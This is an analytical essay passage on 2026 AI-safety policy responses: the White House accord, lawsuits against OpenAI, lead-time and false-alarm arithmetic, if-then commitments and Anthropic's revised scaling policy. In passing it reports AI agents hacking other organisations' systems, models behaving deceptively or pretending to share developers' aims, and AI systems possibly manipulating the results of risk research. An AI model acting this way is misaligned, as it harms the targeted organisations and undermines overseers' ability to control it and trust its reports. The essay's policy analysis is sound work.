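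Each company could have slowed down alone, but each feared that its rivals would not. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by how long they go without a crash.

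Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats had signed letters by 11 August asking the two companies for explanations and calling for hearings.

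A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

The day before, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits each company to monitor its models in training and in use, including for attempts to hack other systems. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an internal team must also check that the controls work. An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board provide further oversight. These commitments address the kind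 of failure that happened in July, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The signatories took more than two months to agree on dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors are due 171 days after the attack. This is much faster than the EU moved on its AI Act, largely because the accord contains no duties that a company could be fined for breaking.

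The most forceful legal response used existing powers and claims. On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It is asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, but is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the case completely without merit. The state of California sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, and asked for both damages and an order to stop. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

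The companies themselves then asked for stronger rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, and a memo that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman released the same day. Amodei wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next limit.

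David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan an attempt to write rules that only large companies can afford. He argued that a laboratory with a single family of models can pay for an audit, but the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use cannot. His criticism has some force against rules that cover every model, but less against Amodei's wait between model generations, which applies to companies using one model to develop the next. Safety advocates add that small models carry their own risks, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

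Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, and the models had continued to improve.

### Whether the incidents caused the response

The July attack may have influenced OpenAI's August pause less than the order of events suggests. OpenAI also attributes the pause to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company determined on 7 August that this was possible, and under its own safety rules that finding called for stricter controls even if no agent had attacked anyone. OpenAI also cites rapid progress in its internal research. The attack probably made the changes faster and broader, but some of them would have happened anyway.

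The government was already acting too. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to the models' hacking abilities. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Without the commission's records, outsiders cannot tell whether the attack widened the inquiry or only drew press attention to it.

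Amodei's September essay also had more than one possible cause. The industry's leaders reached their brief consensus after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the threat to humanity, and the employees' letter was mainly about AI systems automating AI research. Commercial motives could also have influenced the later calls for regulation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei asked Congress for rules that a company of that size could easily afford to follow.

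Anthropic's delay is the clearest evidence against the simple explanation that companies slow down in response to incidents. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model. If so, the longest pause of 2026 was a response to what Anthropic expected its next model to be able to do. By then, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

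## When early warning reduces risk

A warning can prevent harm only if people finish responding within the lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm. Laboratories changed their practice within weeks of the AI agent incidents of 2026, but whether that is fast enough for the next danger depends on how far away it is.

Suppose a model shows an early sign of a danger, and serious harm would take a model whose capability is *d* doublings higher. If each doubling takes *T* months,

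lead time = *d* × *T*

Three doublings on METR's time-horizon scale are an eightfold increase, so the early sign might come from a model that can do two-hour tasks and the harm from one that can do 16-hour tasks. The table's examples of a fast and a slow response are the 7 months DeepMind took to surpass GPT-3 and the 23 months Meta took to replicate it.

| Doubling time | Lead time for three doublings | 7-month response | 23-month response |
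|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 14 months to spare | 2 months late |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5 months to spare | 11 months late |
| 89 days | about 9 months | about 2 months to spare | about 14 months late |

If the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it will double almost six times during a 23-month response. To be ready for a model that can do 16-hour tasks, an organisation that slow would have to start when the best models could do only tasks of about 18 minutes, and few people would find such models alarming.

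### How uncertain the lead time is

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months.

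These estimates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. This shortens the estimated lead time for three doublings by more than three months, without any new advance in AI. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the 89-day estimate is probably slightly too short.

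Nobody knows exactly where the best models are on the scale either. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings. If the true horizon is at the upper bound and horizons double every four months, nearly five months of a 12-month lead time have already passed.

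*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing. But recent forecasts have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the current doubling time is hard to establish.

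When the lead time is uncertain, a response that takes less time than the average lead time can still be more likely than not to arrive too late. If lead times of 9, 12 and 21 months are equally likely, the average is 14 months, but a 13-month response arrives in time in only one case out of three.

Counting doublings is also a crude way to estimate how far off a harm is. METR's tasks involve software, while making a weapon takes laboratory work. The success rate an attacker needs varies too. It can be below 50 per cent if they can try thousands of times, but may have to be much higher if they have only one chance. If the danger comes from people misusing models that anyone can download, the lead time is four to seven months longer, because open-weight models trail the frontier by that much. Outsiders get less lead time when a company keeps a model secret. Anthropic's staff, for example,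 were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. And if Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, the most dangerous systems may give no clear sign until a few months or even days before they surpass people.

### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Warnings can also be wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of new models have some dangerous ability. A test detects 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in light of new evidence, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

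(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. A model flagged by both tests would have a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous.

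Waiting for the second warning avoids about 85 needless precautions, but it misses an additional eight dangerous models and takes time. If the response takes seven months, the second test can take up to five months when the lead time is 12 months, but has to finish in less than two when the lead time is about nine.

To compare the two policies, suppose that a precaution always works if taken in time, that each harm is ten times as large as the burden of a precaution, and that testing adds no burden. Counting each precaution as one unit, acting on the first warning means taking 135 precautions to prevent 40 harms, a net gain of 400 − 135 = 265. Waiting for the second warning means taking 41.5 precautions to prevent 32 harms, a net gain of 320 − 41.5 = 278.5. Waiting is slightly better if every delayed precaution is still in time, but worse if more than about 4 per cent come too late. If each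 harm is more than about 12 times as large as the burden of a precaution, waiting is worse even if none come too late, because the second test misses eight dangers.

A developer can also take a temporary precaution after the first warning and lift it if the second test finds nothing. The chance of danger after that second test would be about 9 per cent, still higher than the original 5 per cent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts works similarly.

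The figure of 77 per cent holds only if the two tests err independently. Two sets of textbook biology questions probably don't, because a model that has memorised the subject will pass both even if it is of little use to someone working in a laboratory. More independent evidence usually takes longer to gather. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

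The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls this general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the report, and over 100 experts contributed to it.

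A false alarm is more harmful when it leads to a rule that is hard to repeal, because a government may keep the useless rule for years. A measure that expires unless someone renews it does much less harm if the warning turns out to be wrong, so it is worth adopting on weaker evidence.

### Deciding before the warning

Responding to a warning takes time partly because people argue about what it means and what to do. They can have some of that argument in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

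His main example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model crosses what he calls a tripwire if it gives a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer must then ensure that determined users can't get this help from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its parameters. Until it can do both, the developer should not deploy or even store the model.

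Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about AI timelines can still agree on such a rule. Those who think the danger is close expect protections soon, and those who think it is remote expect to do little more than some testing. Researchers can also learn from the rule what to test for, and companies can learn which protections they will need. Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for its next threshold. This preparation probably saves more time than the promise, since a company can decide in a day to protect its model but may need a year to build the protection.

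Testing whether a model has crossed the tripwire is difficult. Ideally, researchers would give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but that experiment is obviously impossible. Researchers could instead set novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat program to find out where advice helps most. In practice, most tests are sets of questions that are easier than the real task, so it is reassuring when a model fails them. The results can understate a model's ability if it would do better with different prompts or tools, or overstate it if the model is only repeating answers from its training data.

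Developers can allow for these errors by acting before a model reaches the tripwire. Each doubling of the safety margin adds *T* months of lead time but causes more false alarms. Anthropic's first policy had a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic dropped that figure because its tests couldn't predict how far a model was from a threshold, and admitted that in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the margin.

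Writing the trigger down early also makes it harder to move later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what triggers people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done such things or come close, and concludes that companies should pause. That conclusion is too quick, since some 2020 triggers would have been badly chosen. But imagining those triggers is a useful way to check whether people have changed their standards for good reasons or have just got used to the behaviour.

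If-then commitments work better for sudden, foreseeable catastrophes than for harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought they would eventually need to be backed by regulation. Until then, companies could add an escape clause that applies if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

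### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

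The policy led to stronger protections at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would give novices little help in making weapons. It introduced stronger safeguards, including programs that screen requests and answers, without waiting for proof that the risk was high. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. He is not a neutral judge, as he joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the later revision of the policy and is married to the company's president. Outsiders can at least confirm that the safeguards exist.

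On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could by itself meet the requirements for the most capable models. For the third reason, Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protecting a model's parameters from the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

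Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it needs to match them. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy made warnings less reliable. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop development, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if such pressure lowered a test's detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the test would miss 20 of the 50 dangerous models in the earlier example instead of 10.

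He also thinks a unilateral pause would have looked like "crying wolf". He expected a long period in which Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low but could not yet convince others that it was high. This matches the 30 per cent stage in the example, where a cautious company has reason to act but a sceptical government can still say the warning is probably a false alarm.

Critics reply that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answers that he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal and that the policy always allowed for revision. Earlier versions did have an escape clause, in a footnote. In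 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its word.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. But they expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to have less effect than a pause would have, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Anthropic also still writes most of the reports about itself.

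An if-then commitment gives people outside a company lead time only if it is still in force when the trigger comes. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy no later than the day they take effect, so it may give no advance notice. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, four revisions after the February rewrite. A notice period long enough for others to prepare would help, and so would a law, because a company can't repeal it.

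Still, the pledge may not have been the main influence on Anthropic's own behaviour. In April the company said it remained free to pause, and in November it announced the longest pause of the year. This shows that a company can slow down without promising to, although nobody outside Anthropic could have planned for the pause.

### When slow uptake lowers risk

A slow response to a new capability can give everyone more time to prepare. If rivals are slow to believe a result, they spend less on the next model, and the doubling time *T* rises. An increase from four months to five adds three months to the lead time for three doublings. For someone building a safeguard, that is as useful as finishing the work three months sooner.

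A warning can also increase risk by showing rivals what is possible, as publicity about GPT-3 did. If a striking demonstration of a dangerous skill starts a race that cuts the doubling time from seven months to four, the lead time for three doublings falls from 21 months to 12. A 15-month safety programme that would have finished in time is then three months late. Researchers who report a danger can reduce this effect by publishing what defenders need and withholding the method, though rivals may learn enough just from knowing that the method worked.

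Slow uptake lowers risk if it delays rivals more than it delays safety researchers, security staff and regulators. But people who doubt that AI can do something are slow both to build it and to guard against it. Slowing both equally doesn't help, because if the lead time and the response time both double, a response that would have been late is still late, by twice as many months.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which developers slow down. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Data on how quickly developers match each other's models support part of this argument. The median model stays on top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, so if a single leader stopped for six months, others would probably overtake it within weeks and keep advancing the frontier. Its pause would add only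 weeks to everyone's lead time, whereas a six-month pause by all the leading developers would add nearly six months.

The same argument suits a company that wants to continue, and every leading developer can make it. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic partly did this in November, when its chief executive asked for the government to have the power to block training and releases.

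Slow uptake also delays useful products, including better tools for defence, and it can leave chips and ideas unused, which can make later progress more abrupt. If security teams adopt a new model as slowly as criminals do, neither side gains much. Slowness most clearly helps when a capability is much more useful for attack than for defence and somebody is using the extra time to prepare.

### If AI does the research

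AI systems that do research could shorten both the lead time and the response time. Anthropic warns that automating AI research alone could make every other threat develop very quickly. Its threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In April it clarified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity.

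Suppose AI-run research cuts the doubling time from four months to two. The lead time for three doublings then falls from 12 months to six. A seven-month response might consist of four months of research on a remedy and three months of decisions, negotiation and installation. If AI also doubles the speed of the safety research, the response takes five months, and the time to spare shrinks from five months to one. If only two of the seven months were research, the response would take six months and there would be no time to spare.

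To keep up, the whole response would have to become twice as fast. If human decisions that AI can't speed up take half the response time, even instant research would only just be enough. Capability research also has bottlenecks, such as chip supply and the length of training runs, but a threshold based on overall progress already includes their effect.

AI will probably shorten lead time more than response time wherever the response depends on boards, courts or legislatures. It may speed up technical repairs more, since Anthropic's automated researchers overtook the best human ideas within hours, though only where people had already built a test for the problem. Companies can reduce the remaining delay if, before AI speeds up, they choose the tests, the triggers and the people with authority to stop work.

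Checking the evidence may take longer, however. Anthropic notes that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the results, so people would have to examine those results very carefully. In February 2026, its threshold for this danger was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.
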